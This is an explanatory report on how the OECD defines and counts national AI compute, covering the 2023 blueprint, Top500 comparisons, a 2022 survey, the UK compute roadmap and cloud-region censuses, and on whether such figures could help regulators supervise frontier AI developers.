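# How the OECD measures national AI compute, and whether the figures can support AI oversight

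## What is AI compute, and why did the OECD start to count it?

AI compute is the specialised hardware and software that trains and runs artificial intelligence systems. Since 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has worked on defining AI compute and finding ways to measure how much each country has. The work came out of economic policy, because governments were writing national AI strategies and spending public money on computers, often without knowing what their countries already had. Lawmakers in several places have since begun to use the amount of computation that goes into a model to decide which developers to supervise. It is an open question whether figures made for investment planning can also help a state supervise the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their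 time.

### Chips, clusters and clouds

Most AI work runs on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which chipmakers first built to draw images. Google designed its own kind of accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic but needs more time and energy, so developers now train most machine-learning systems on accelerators.

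A large model needs far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so engineers use fast networks to connect accelerators into clusters, where thousands can work on one job. The OECD cautions in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one larger machine with the same total speed, because a workload cannot run across several supercomputers. This is too strong as an absolute rule, since developers can split some training runs between well-connected sites, but it holds for machines that were not built to work together. Adding up all the chips in a country can therefore overstate the size of the largest job that anyone there could run.

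Clusters also differ in who may use them. Strier (2021), in *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, a note on how the OECD's work would proceed, sorts clouds by operator and purpose. In a public cloud, a commercial provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud rents computing on demand to anyone who pays. Only a company's own units, staff and suppliers can use a private cloud, and a cluster that an AI developer builds for its own models is much the same. Governments also fund research clouds for scientists, closed clouds for public agencies and "sovereign" clouds for their citizens. According to RAND's *AI ecosystems in the Netherlands and the UK* (2026), the British government invests directly in supercomputers for AI, while the Dutch government relies more on infrastructure that EU countries share.

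Some AI also runs outside data centres, on phones, cameras and vehicles. Engineers call this "the edge". Strier cited a prediction that 80% of the world's AI compute would move there within a few years, but he left edge compute out of the first count because measuring trillions of devices was impractical.

### Training and inference, rates and totals

Developers need compute at two stages. In training, software adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many passes through a body of data. In inference, the trained model produces an output from a new input, such as an answer to a question or a label for a picture. One training run takes far more computation than one inference, but the OECD expects inference to take more over a system's whole life, because developers train a model only a few times and users may run it constantly. A large cloud provider cited by the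 OECD estimated that business customers spent 3–4.5% of their computing budgets on training and 4–4.5% on inference. That estimate predates the boom in generative AI, so the percentages are of little use now. It is still difficult to tell training from inference, because the same accelerators can often do both. An outsider who knows only that a building holds 10,000 accelerators cannot tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

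The basic unit for measuring compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware can work, while FLOP without the "per second" measures the total work done, just as kilometres per hour measure speed and kilometres measure distance. Training compute, the quantity that matters in the laws on AI developers, is a total.

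An accelerator with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s might achieve 40% of that peak on a real workload, a share that engineers call utilisation. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would then run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and perform roughly 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A cluster of 10,000 chips at the same utilisation would reach that total in nine days. The two clusters could therefore produce models with identical training compute, although one has ten times the capacity. To calculate a model's training compute from a cluster's peak speed, an analyst has to know the utilisation, how long the run lasted and how much of the cluster it used.

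The OECD itself has confused computing speed with total computation. Its blueprint defines "FLOPS" as floating-point operations per second but then uses the term for the total computation needed to train modern systems, which researchers estimate has grown by hundreds of thousands of times since 2012. The error doesn't cast doubt on the trend, but anyone who took the unit literally would think the figure described the speed of machines.

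### What the OECD can and cannot do

The OECD was founded in 1961 to stimulate economic progress and world trade (Global Government Forum, *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI*, 2021). By 2024 it had 38 member countries (Kowalski and Mackenzie, *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Its main tools are comparable statistics, standards that governments agree on, and peer pressure, which it applies by publishing comparisons and reviews. In 2024, for example, it assessed how governments were implementing its Recommendation on AI and whether the text was still relevant (OECD, 2024). A government that lags may be embarrassed in front of its peers, but the OECD has no stronger penalty.

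The OECD has even less power over companies. The law firm White & Case notes that the AI principles of the OECD and similar bodies impose no legal obligations on businesses, and that the consistency they should encourage between member countries does not seem to have come about. The OECD cannot enter a data centre, demand a developer's records or fine anyone. This has shaped the compute figures from the start. When the project began, VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs of national governments* explained that private firms could choose to share information but did not have to. Two years later, the OECD reported that a handful of hardware, software and cloud companies dominated the market, and that data on supply and demand were hard to obtain and in some cases commercially sensitive.

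### From a principle to an expert group

The formal basis for the count is the OECD's Recommendation on AI of May 2019, in which more than 40 countries agreed on a set of principles. One of them is that governments should foster a "digital ecosystem for trustworthy AI", including the infrastructure beneath it. Under the Recommendation, the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy must also develop measurements for evidence-based AI policy. The OECD's concept note *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (October 2020) cites both passages as grounds for measuring the supply of AI computing by country and region. The 2019 clause it quotes mentions only "digital technologies and infrastructure", whereas the OECD's Principle 2.2 now explicitly mentions computational infrastructure.

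News of the task force came out in January 2021. Its leader was Keith Strier, a vice president at NVIDIA, which sells accelerators. He told VentureBeat that a head of government would want to know how much AI infrastructure the country has, how this compares with other countries, and whether it is enough. Jack Clark, formerly policy director at the AI developer OpenAI, compared compute with electricity and oil, and said it would be hard to make policy on such resources if nobody measured them. Karine Perset, who ran the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, said that some member countries were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". She hoped for a single metric that economists could compare with income per head or inequality.

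The task force had planned a first framework for autumn 2021, but the blueprint came out in spring 2023, and in it the OECD conceded that compute was too complex for one all-encompassing unit. The task force had also meant to start with government-owned data centres and supercomputers, then move on to national AI clouds, and to leave out military systems, edge devices and the commercial public cloud. The OECD's *AI Compute* page now describes counting the public cloud instead. The scope probably changed for a practical reason, since providers publish the locations of their cloud regions and analysts can record them without anyone's permission.

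The task force became the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, which met from April 2021. The group also studied the environmental effects of computing in a joint project with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. When the blueprint appeared, the group's co-chairs were Strier of NVIDIA, Tamsin Heath of the UK government's department for digital policy, and Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Members came from ministries, universities, chipmakers, cloud providers and consulting firms. Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting, with a contribution from Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Heim works on compute governance, the study of how states might use computing hardware to influence AI development.

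NVIDIA's role deserves some caution because the group started from the worry that countries may have too little AI compute, and a company that sells the chips gains if governments agree. Anthropic was not a disinterested party either. These interests are not evidence that the figures are biased, and the OECD could hardly have done the work without the industry's knowledge.

The group's name has changed since, and the OECD's website uses it inconsistently. In June 2026 the OECD's *AI Compute and the Environment* page still used "Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate", while members' profiles, such as that of the economist Verena Weber, already used "Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience". By September the OECD's main page on AI compute used "Expert Group on AI Compute". In November the site menu above the OECD blog post *From dialogue to delivery* had a single entry for AI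 compute, which covered both computing capacity and its environmental impact. These look like successive names for one group rather than signs of a split into two, though the OECD does not seem to have announced either a renaming or a split.

### The compute divide

The OECD began the project out of concern about a "compute divide", a gap between those who can get enough computing power to build and use advanced AI and those who cannot. It applies the term both to countries and to groups within a country, especially industry and academia.

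The task force's early evidence of the gap between countries came from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. In the OECD blog post *Measuring compute capacity*, it reported that fewer than 31 countries had a machine on the 2021 list, that most of the machines were in the United States and China, and that the global south was almost absent. The list is weak evidence about AI in particular, because it ranks machines by how fast they solve a set of linear equations. In the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, Strier and the economist Saurabh Mishra counted the words in 40 national AI plans and found that an average plan had 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.2%, dealt with compute. Word counts are a crude measure, because one sentence can commit a government to a very large purchase, but they support the claim that most planners had given the hardware little thought.

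The OECD drew on research showing that, within countries, industry increasingly trained the largest models and supplied the computing for them, while universities and other public institutions could not afford to. Small firms also have trouble getting computing. When a British public fund offered it to start-ups, more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. A project that uses 500 GPUs for eight weeks needs 672,000 GPU-hours, so the applicants asked for enough to run about a hundred such projects. However, the article is an opinion piece by an employee of a company that sells computing, and applicants have good reason to ask for a lot when the computing is subsidised. The demand was clearly large, but the figure does not show how much they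 would have requested at full price.

More recent figures on the gap between countries come from Oxford University. *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, a GZERO Media article on these figures, reports that American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. It also puts the American and Chinese share of global computing power at 90%. TechRadar, citing the same university, reports instead that the two countries' firms operate more than 90% of specialised AI data centres. The hub counts fit TechRadar's version, since American and Chinese companies run about 95% of the 132 hubs in the three groups. But one hub may hold many times the chips of another, so the share of hubs doesn't show the share of computing power. The figures also sort hubs by the operator's nationality, so a hub that an American company runs in Brazil would count as American.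 That may suit a ministry worried about dependence on foreign firms, but a regulator who wants to know what is on its own territory needs a count by location.

### Investment planning and supervision

Strier listed eight examples of goals that a measure of national compute might serve, including economic growth, competition in the digital economy, the national science agenda, attracting start-ups and responding faster to natural disasters. The goal closest to security is detecting cyber-threats to critical infrastructure, and none concerns the oversight of companies that build AI.

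The emphasis in 2026 is much the same. In February, ministers on the council of GPAI (2026), which by then was in an integrated partnership with the OECD, listed new live data on AI compute capacity among their priorities, in the same line as data on AI investment. In November, the OECD's latest survey of the digital economy treated access to computing, skills and data as conditions for wider use of AI by businesses, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

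A planning ministry needs to know how much hardware a country has and whether its firms and researchers can use it, while a supervisor of frontier developers needs to know which company is training which model and with how much total computation. The case for using the same figures for both purposes rests on Clark's 2021 point that compute is a key input to AI and that counting it captures part of what a country can build. If so, national statistics might at least show a supervisor where a very large training run is possible, depending on what the OECD counts.

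## What does the 2023 blueprint ask governments to measure?

In the blueprint, the OECD defines AI compute, sets out the questions that a government should answer before it spends money on computing, and lists indicators that could help to answer them. It does not include a count of any country's AI compute. The OECD's website dates the first version to 28 February 2023, and the current text is a revision from June of that year. The OECD originally wrote in the abstract that no country had data on its AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it, and later changed "data" to "sufficient data". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because Canada had launched a needs assessment for its research computing in 2020 and the United Kingdom had started a similar review in 2022.

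### What counts as AI compute

Between April 2021 and April 2022, the expert group held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey to develop a working definition of AI compute. The OECD says it consists of "one or more stacks of hardware and software". A stack is a set of layers that have to work together, including processors, memory, storage, the network between the machines and the software that runs on them, so a count of chips covers only one layer.

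The stacks must also be "used to support specialised AI workloads". In an earlier blog post, the OECD described a specialised stack "engineered to support" such workloads, and the change of verb affects what a statistician would count. If a weather service bought a supercomputer for simulations but runs AI models on it at night, the machine qualifies under the blueprint's wording but not under the earlier one. However, the blueprint's commentary describes AI compute as hardware and software specialised for AI, which could exclude the same machine. The definition therefore doesn't settle how to treat mixed-use machines, which include many national supercomputers.

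Finally, the stacks must do this work "in an efficient manner", by which the OECD mainly means efficient in time and energy. The OECD sets no minimum and includes everything from the clusters of the largest cloud providers to a data scientist's laptop. Laptops matter for policy because a government can widen access cheaply by subsidising them for students, but in practice nobody is likely to count them.

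The OECD uses an even broader term, "national AI compute capacity", for all the resources that can support AI development and use towards a country's policy goals. These could include a machine that has never run an AI program or a rented cluster abroad.

### Why there is no single unit

Any layer of a stack can limit the performance of the others. Engineers measure processors in operations per second, memory in bytes and networks in bytes per second, and how far a faster network makes up for a slower chip depends on the job. The OECD adds that the usual benchmarks define performance under very strict conditions and may not suit all the AI systems in a country.

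A processor's speed varies with the number of bits it uses to store each number. A suitable chip can do more operations per second when it uses fewer bits. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits per number, while AI models can work with far fewer. According to the UK government's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025), developers prefer 16 or 32 bits for training and commonly choose 8 or 4 for inference.

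The Chinese supercomputer LineShine ranks differently depending on the benchmark. In June 2026 the Top500 list ranked it first in the world on Linpack, a test of solving linear equations, at 2.198 exaflop/s (1 exaflop/s is 10^18 operations per second) (TOP500, 2026). It came fourth, with 7.92 exaflop/s, on a benchmark that mixes high and low precision and is closer to AI work. LineShine has no accelerators, so it gains less from lower precision than its rivals do.

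The OECD also considered sorting AI systems into classes, such as "leadership-class" and "centre-class", and counting how many a country has in each. It thought this would be less specific but easier for policymakers to use. However, it did not say where one class ends and the next begins, so two governments could put the same machine in different classes. It also uses "FLOPS" for both speeds and totals, so anyone who collects figures in that unit could confuse the two.

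### Three questions and a great many more

The OECD wants a national compute plan to answer three questions:

- How much AI compute does the country have?
- How much does it need, and is the present amount enough for its AI strategy?
- How does it compare with other countries?

The 2023 blueprint divides national AI compute into three dimensions. Capacity covers the availability and use of compute. Effectiveness covers whether a country can make good use of its compute, and includes people, policy, innovation and access. Resilience covers security and sovereignty, including location, ownership and supply chains, as well as environmental sustainability, which the OECD treats more fully in a separate report.

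Most of the measurement falls under capacity, where the OECD proposes a framework of supply and demand. On the supply side, a government would inventory its general-purpose compute, work out how much of it can run AI, and break that down into central clusters, clouds and edge devices. It would also check how much of that supply users can access. On the demand side, it would ask which ministries, firms and researchers need AI compute, for which applications, and whether for training or inference. It would then project future supply and demand by forecasting hardware improvements and new AI uses, and keep monitoring which machines are becoming obsolete.

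These headings are sensible, but the OECD lists more than 60 further questions under them and gives no method for turning the answers into a figure. Answering some of them would take a research project each, such as how demand for compute differs between industries, or what share of current systems a country could upgrade cheaply.

How much compute a country needs also depends on what it wants to do. The OECD distinguishes "scale-up" policy, which funds a few large systems that can train the most complex models, from "scale-out" policy, which spreads the money over many smaller ones. Thailand and Indonesia have mostly scaled out, with government-supported clusters at several universities. Suppose two countries each own 10,000 identical accelerators, and one keeps them in a single cluster while the other divides them among 50 universities. The first is better placed to train a large model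 and the second to teach students, so neither government could tell from the total alone whether it had enough.

The OECD describes two hypothetical countries, without using any numbers, to show how needs might differ. An emerging economy with good telecommunications but few data centres would look at how to draw on the global supply of compute and train its workforce. An advanced economy with large data centres would look at whether local businesses can get access to them.

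### The list of possible indicators

An annex to the blueprint lists indicators that the expert group was still discussing. They fall into eight groups.

| Group | What a government could count |
|---|---|
| High-performance computing clusters | Processors, memory and power use; number and ownership of data centres; benchmark scores; share of capacity in use for AI; users; costs |
| Compute demand of AI systems | Average compute for training and inference, by application; size of datasets and models; expected number of inferences; whether the creators of leading systems are public or private |
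| Talent and skills | Skills in employment databases; students and graduates in relevant degrees; providers of training |
| Private cloud providers | Market shares in AI compute; rental prices over time |
| National AI plans | Mentions of compute initiatives, and an assessment of their content |
| Public-sector spending | Share of each ministry's spending; owned machines against rented cloud; international programmes and partnerships |
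| Private-sector spending | Share of spending on compute, by industry and size of firm |
| Supply chains | Assessments of the main hardware suppliers and of risks from natural disasters and geopolitics |

The utilisation rate of clusters is probably the most useful entry for an investment planner, because buying more machines won't help if existing ones are idle. The OECD describes this rate as average use compared with available supply, which is different from the share of a chip's peak speed that is used.

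A supervisor of AI developers would look first at the group on demand, because it includes training compute. But the proposed figure is an average for each type of application, and the largest training run could be many times bigger. The OECD would also record only whether the creator of a leading system is public or private, not which organisation it is.

The OECD acknowledges that much of the data may not exist in public or at the national level. It reviewed existing sources and found few designed to measure AI compute. Two international rankings in its review, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, take part of their infrastructure scores from the Top500. If all three rank the same country near the top, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share some data.

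### A trial with the Top500

The OECD tried out one of these sources itself, the November 2022 edition of the Top500. The list included at least one machine from each of 34 economies. The OECD counted the machines in each economy and added up their Linpack scores.

| Country | Machines | Share of machines | Share of summed performance | Average per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 162 | 32% | 11% | about 3 petaflop/s |
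| United States | 127 | 25% | 44% | about 17 petaflop/s |
| Japan | 31 | 6% | 13% | about 20 petaflop/s |

A petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s. The averages are derived from the OECD's shares and the combined performance of all 500 machines, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) gives as 4.86 exaflop/s. TOP500's *ORNL’s Exaflop Machine Frontier Keeps Top Spot* (2022) lists 126 American machines, one fewer than the OECD counted, a negligible difference.

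China comes first by number of machines and third by performance. One American machine, Frontier, accounts for much of the gap. It scored 1.102 exaflop/s, about twice the total for all the Chinese machines on the list. Without Frontier, the American share of performance would fall from 44% to about 28%.

Neither way of counting measures AI capacity, because Linpack tests high-precision arithmetic and the list does not distinguish machines suited to AI. According to TOP500, only 179 of the 500 machines had accelerators or similar chips, so most were poorly suited to training large models.

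The summed scores also don't show that separate supercomputers normally can't share one training run, because the links between them are much slower than the links inside each machine. The OECD included this warning with its chart and called the result only a "preliminary and directional" proxy.

The missing machines may matter even more. Owners choose whether to submit a score, and insideHPC's *TOP500* (2022) reported that China had stopped submitting information on its leading systems. According to HPCwire, at least two Chinese exascale machines (capable of about 1 exaflop/s) were missing from the list, probably because of tensions with the United States. If each had scored 1 exaflop/s, China's share of performance would have been about 37% and the American share about 31%, reversing the order of the two countries.

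By June 2026 the United States had 162 machines on the list and China had 30, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). China is very unlikely to have lost four fifths of its supercomputing in under four years. Older machines drop off the list as faster ones arrive, and Chinese owners were not submitting replacements. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that LineShine was China's first listing in three years, and that experts thought its first place might show Beijing's wish to appear self-sufficient more than China's position in the AI race. In November, TOP500 (2026) reported no other large Chinese machine and only 27 new machines worldwide, the lowest number ever.

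The Top500 also has gaps outside China. Some sites run the Linpack test when they set up a machine but never submit the score (The Next Platform, 2025). In the June 2026 top ten, Microsoft's Eagle was the only machine from a commercial cloud provider, while the Italian energy company Eni had two. The Top500 is still a good record of public scientific computing, which it was created to track, but a poor guide to the clusters of companies that build frontier models.

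### The 2022 survey

In March and April 2022, the expert group also ran an online survey asking organisations about their own computing. It was intended for people who knew something about AI compute, and 118 responded. The OECD calls these responses "complete" in the main text, but according to the annex some respondents filled in only part of the questionnaire. Each question received between 77 and 118 answers.

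Of the 78 respondents who answered the question on measurement, 27% (about 21 people) said their organisation measured its AI compute, 22% said it used some metrics but not regularly, 31% said it did not measure its compute at all, and 20% did not know. Of the 77 who answered a question about access, 52% had trouble getting enough AI compute. Of the 108 who answered a question about barriers, 44% named cost as the main one, 20% named expertise, and 13% named availability.

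The sample was far from representative. About 64% of respondents worked in organisations with more than 250 people. Americans made up 24% of respondents, all of Asia 5% (about six people), and the United Kingdom and Africa 2% each. The sample was not random, so the OECD could not use it to estimate a margin of error. The OECD also sought out people with relevant knowledge, whose organisations are probably more likely than most to measure their compute. If so, the share of all organisations that measure it would be lower than 27%.

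The answers on spending are harder to use. The OECD reports that 37% of respondents did not know what share of their organisation's costs went on AI compute, 5% said none, 26% said between 10% and 40%, and 3% said half or more. These add up to only 71%, and the OECD does not account for the rest in the text.

The survey supports the modest conclusion that a national statistics office could not simply add up figures collected from organisations, because many organisations had none. It does not show how many governments measured their national capacity, since only a fifth of respondents worked for a government and the question was about their own organisation.

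### AI use, trade secrets and borders

Even an organisation that keeps good records may be unable to say how much of its computing is for AI, because the same data centre can run a climate simulation in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Google estimated that machine learning accounted for less than 15% of its energy use between 2019 and 2021. The cloud provider that gave the OECD its estimates for training and inference estimated that business customers spent a total of 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI. About 40% of that AI spending went on platforms with ordinary processors, which a count of accelerators alone would miss. Counting whole data centres would include much other work. These shares are out of date, but AI is still difficult to separate from other work.

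That cloud provider refused to let the OECD name it, citing commercial confidentiality. A company that will not be named beside a rough percentage is unlikely to volunteer the size of each cluster and the identity of its customers. The OECD suggests that companies, governments, universities and statistical offices collect data together.

It is also unclear which compute belongs to which country. If an American company owns a cluster in Sweden and rents it to a French firm, the cluster is Swedish by location, American by ownership and French by use. The OECD says governments might call compute "sovereign" if it is subject to their laws, which points to Sweden here, although the American owner must also obey American law. Counts by location and by owner serve different purposes, as with the Oxford figures on computing hubs, and an economist studying French industry would need a third count,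 by user.

Jointly funded machines raise the same problem. TOP500 lists JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, under Germany because it is in Jülich. But it belongs to EuroHPC, a European programme that shares computing among its member countries, so researchers elsewhere in Europe may depend on a machine that isn't counted in their own country's total.

The OECD lets each country decide what counts as "domestic" compute. This is reasonable for a ministry drawing up its own plan, but it undermines comparison between countries. If Sweden counted by location, the United States by ownership and France by use, all three would count chips that were located in Sweden, owned by an American company and used in France. International comparison requires every country to use the same rule, even if some governments would choose a different one for themselves.

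### A test case: the British compute plan

When the OECD wrote the blueprint, its policy database held more than 800 AI initiatives from over 69 countries and territories, but few national AI plans had a specific programme for assessing compute capacity and needs. The United Kingdom is a good place to look for progress since then because three British officials had co-chaired the expert group at various times. It is also a favourable case, so we can't judge how other governments have done from its record.

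The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published in July, sets out plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. It puts the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for AI, at 21 "AI exaFLOPS", which the government intends to raise to 420 by 2030. This is a clear baseline for public research, but it leaves out private clusters. The box that explains the unit also doesn't specify the numerical precision of the calculations, so it would be wrong to conclude that Britain's 21 exaFLOPS are nearly ten times LineShine's 2.2.

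The UK government measures national compute capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. It wants at least 6 GW of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, about three times the current estimate according to RCR Wireless News' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*. That implies around 2 GW in 2025. Power is easier to observe than chips, but it is an imperfect substitute because new hardware can do several times as much work per gigawatt as old hardware. On the Linpack scores and power figures that TOP500 published in June 2026, the American machine El Capitan performs about 61 billion operations per second for each watt, while Japan's older Fugaku manages about 15.

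The UK government has more figures on need than on the other questions, though most of them come from a consultancy. In modelling for the evidence annex, McKinsey projected that British demand for AI compute would grow from 1.8 GW in 2024 to as much as 13.6 GW in 2035, and that without intervention the country could be 5 GW short by 2030. It expected inference to rise from 16% of demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. The government cautions that these projections do not represent its final view. They do compare supply with demand, as the OECD proposed, though the spread between McKinsey's scenarios suggests how little anyone knows about demand ten years ahead.

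The UK government uses ranks and sums of money to compare the country with others, but none of these figures compares Britain's total compute with another country's. Greater London is among the five largest data-centre markets in the world, and the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates have each committed billions of dollars to public compute. A planned supercomputer in Edinburgh would have ranked among the world's top five in 2025, but it is not due until 2027, and LineShine has since moved every earlier leader down a place.

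The British documents also repeat the OECD's confusion of units. The roadmap uses "exaFLOP" to mean a rate of 10^18 calculations per second, but the evidence annex uses it to mean an amount when it reports the government's count of models whose training took more than 100,000 exaFLOPs, or 10^23 operations in total. If the AI Research Resource could run a single job at its full peak speed of 21 exaFLOPS, it would complete that many operations in about 80 minutes. A reader who missed this difference might conclude that the country's public machines were thousands of times too small for such training.

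Much of the roadmap would fit under the blueprint's other headings, such as skills, access, the range of suppliers and sustainability. This overlap doesn't prove that the blueprint influenced the roadmap, since British reviews had already raised several of the same issues. Later reports on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 track its delivery more than the amount of compute. In a one-year update, ministers counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as complete, including work on five "AI Growth Zones" for new data centres. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, written the month the roadmap came out, warned that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW by 2030 at the current pace of construction.

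The British figures would not be enough for an international comparison, because other governments may choose different units and boundaries. The OECD has since tried to collect comparable data itself, starting with public clouds. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* presents that work as a way to put the blueprint's framework into practice.

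## How does the OECD count AI compute country by country today?

The OECD counts the places where anyone can rent AI chips, not the chips themselves. Cloud providers publish lists of the machines customers can rent in each region. Analysts can use these lists to work out which countries host which AI chips, without asking any company for its records.

The OECD's method has two versions. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a count of cloud regions, the geographic areas in which a provider offers its services. The data now on the OECD's AI website, OECD.AI, come from a count of availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. The two counts also cover different providers, so a figure from one is not comparable with a figure from the other. Readers could easily compare them by mistake,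 because the OECD's overview page on AI compute still describes the region count.

### Counting cloud regions

A customer who rents computing usually has to choose the region where it will run, so providers have to show what each region offers. The region count uses this information in four steps:

1. Choose the providers. The OECD chose nine, which together account for over 70% of worldwide spending on public clouds.
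2. List all their cloud regions, using the providers' websites and the screens on which customers order machines, and note the country of each.
3. Record which types of accelerator each region offers.
4. Add up the results for each economy and classify it by whether it hosts chips suitable for training, chips suitable only for running finished models, or neither.

OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* lists the nine as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale. The 70% is their share of all cloud spending, including ordinary storage and web hosting, so their share of AI computing could be higher or lower.

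The OECD started with public clouds because small firms, universities and public agencies can all use them, and because these clouds are central to developing and running generative AI. They are also easier to observe than private clusters or government machines.

Although users can rent machines in other countries, the OECD says location matters because nearby machines respond faster, data centres can bring jobs and investment, and a government has legal authority over what is on its territory.

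### The 2023 pilot

The OECD reports a 2023 pilot study with six providers. The study's figures match those in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), so both publications almost certainly use the same census. Two of the paper's three authors worked at the Oxford Internet Institute.

The census covered the cloud regions of AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as of October 2023 and checked them for five NVIDIA chips. Three were flagship models: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100, which the census dates to 2023. NVIDIA had made the other two, the A800 and H800, to sell to China under US export rules, until the United States extended the rules to cover them. The census found neither on offer anywhere.

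There were 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, and 101 of the regions were in OECD member countries. By coincidence, 101 is also the number of regions worldwide that offered any GPU, and a reader could easily confuse the two figures. Only 52 regions met both conditions, going by the country table in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. A selection from that table shows how much countries differed:

| Country | Cloud regions | Regions with any GPU | Regions with V100 | Regions with A100 | Regions with H100 |
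|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

China had the most regions with GPUs, while the United States had far more regions with the better chips. Together they had 49 such regions, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. The Top500 showed a similar split a year earlier, when China led by number of machines and the United States by performance.

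Of its 38 members, the OECD counted 13 with chips suitable for training advanced AI and four with chips suitable only for deployment. In the country table, the 13 with an A100 or H100 in at least one region were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey had only V100s. Of the remaining 21 members, five (Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland and Spain) had cloud regions without any of these GPUs, and 16 had no region from the six providers.

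The table overstates the number of cloud regions in the EU. It gives the 27 members a total of 34, 11 of them with GPUs, but the entries for the individual EU countries add up to only 29 and nine. Norway, Switzerland and Turkey would account for the difference exactly, so the total probably includes them by mistake. The EU totals for A100s and H100s are correct because none of the three countries had any.

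### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the census to sort the world into three groups. The "Compute North" is the 17 economies, including the United States and China, with at least one region offering an A100 or H100. The "Compute South" is the 13 economies whose best chip was the V100. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", with no public cloud AI compute by this measure. This group includes Norway and the United Arab Emirates as well as the world's low-income countries.

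The names suggest a division between rich and poor countries, and the data mostly fit. Under the paper's classification, India was the only global south country in the Compute North, and Switzerland was the only global north country in the Compute South. However, a country needed only one chip type in one region to be placed in the top group. Israel, with a single region, was therefore in the same group as the United States, which had at least 18 regions suitable for training.

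The groups also depend heavily on which chip the authors set as the minimum for training. They treated the A100 as good enough and the V100 as too slow. Requiring an H100 would have left only the United States and the Netherlands in the Compute North, while accepting the V100 would have expanded it to 30 countries and emptied the Compute South. Their choice was reasonable for 2023, but it was a judgement about which chips were practical for the largest models of the day. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, on V100s.

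A developer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them. The authors asked about this in ten interviews with people in policy, research and the cloud companies. Interviewees suggested that Chinese regions might hold more V100s to compensate for their lower performance. They also generally agreed that American regions probably held more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, and the authors conclude that counting chips would probably widen the gaps. The evidence is informed opinion from people the authors found through their own professional networks, none of whom would or could give a number.

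A count of public clouds misses some AI compute, as in Finland. The census found one cloud region there and no GPUs, which puts the country in the Compute Desert. But the Finnish town of Kajaani is home to LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The census excluded LUMI both because governments own it and because its chips are not from NVIDIA. It also excluded Google's TPUs, for what the authors call logistical reasons, although they think TPUs make up a significant fraction of all AI compute.

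The paper offers several explanations for the American lead. Export controls kept H100s out of Chinese public clouds, but they can't explain why Brazil or Thailand had only V100s. New chips may reach distant markets later, in which case the gap should narrow. Or cloud companies may have put their most powerful machines in the United States, near the first large group of AI developers. They would then have had little reason to build the same elsewhere, because customers abroad could send their training jobs to the United States, and the gap could last. When running a finished model, however, users notice a delay if the machine is far away, which would explain why the V100s were more evenly spread.

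Repeating the census would be a good way to choose between these explanations. If the A100 and H100 had reached most of the 13 economies in the Compute South by now, the case for slow diffusion would be stronger. The comparison would work only if the analysts kept the same unit, providers and chips, but the OECD has since changed all three.

### Counting availability zones

For the data now on its website, the OECD uses software to query each provider's application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program can request data from another. The queries need nothing more than an ordinary account or access key. For every provider, the software retrieves:

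- the regions and the availability zones within them
- the "instances" on offer in each zone, which are rentable combinations of processor, memory and sometimes a GPU
- the model and attributes of any GPU in each instance.

The OECD then puts every chip model into one of four tiers, using documentation and expert advice:

| Tier | Training | Fine-tuning | Inference | Examples |
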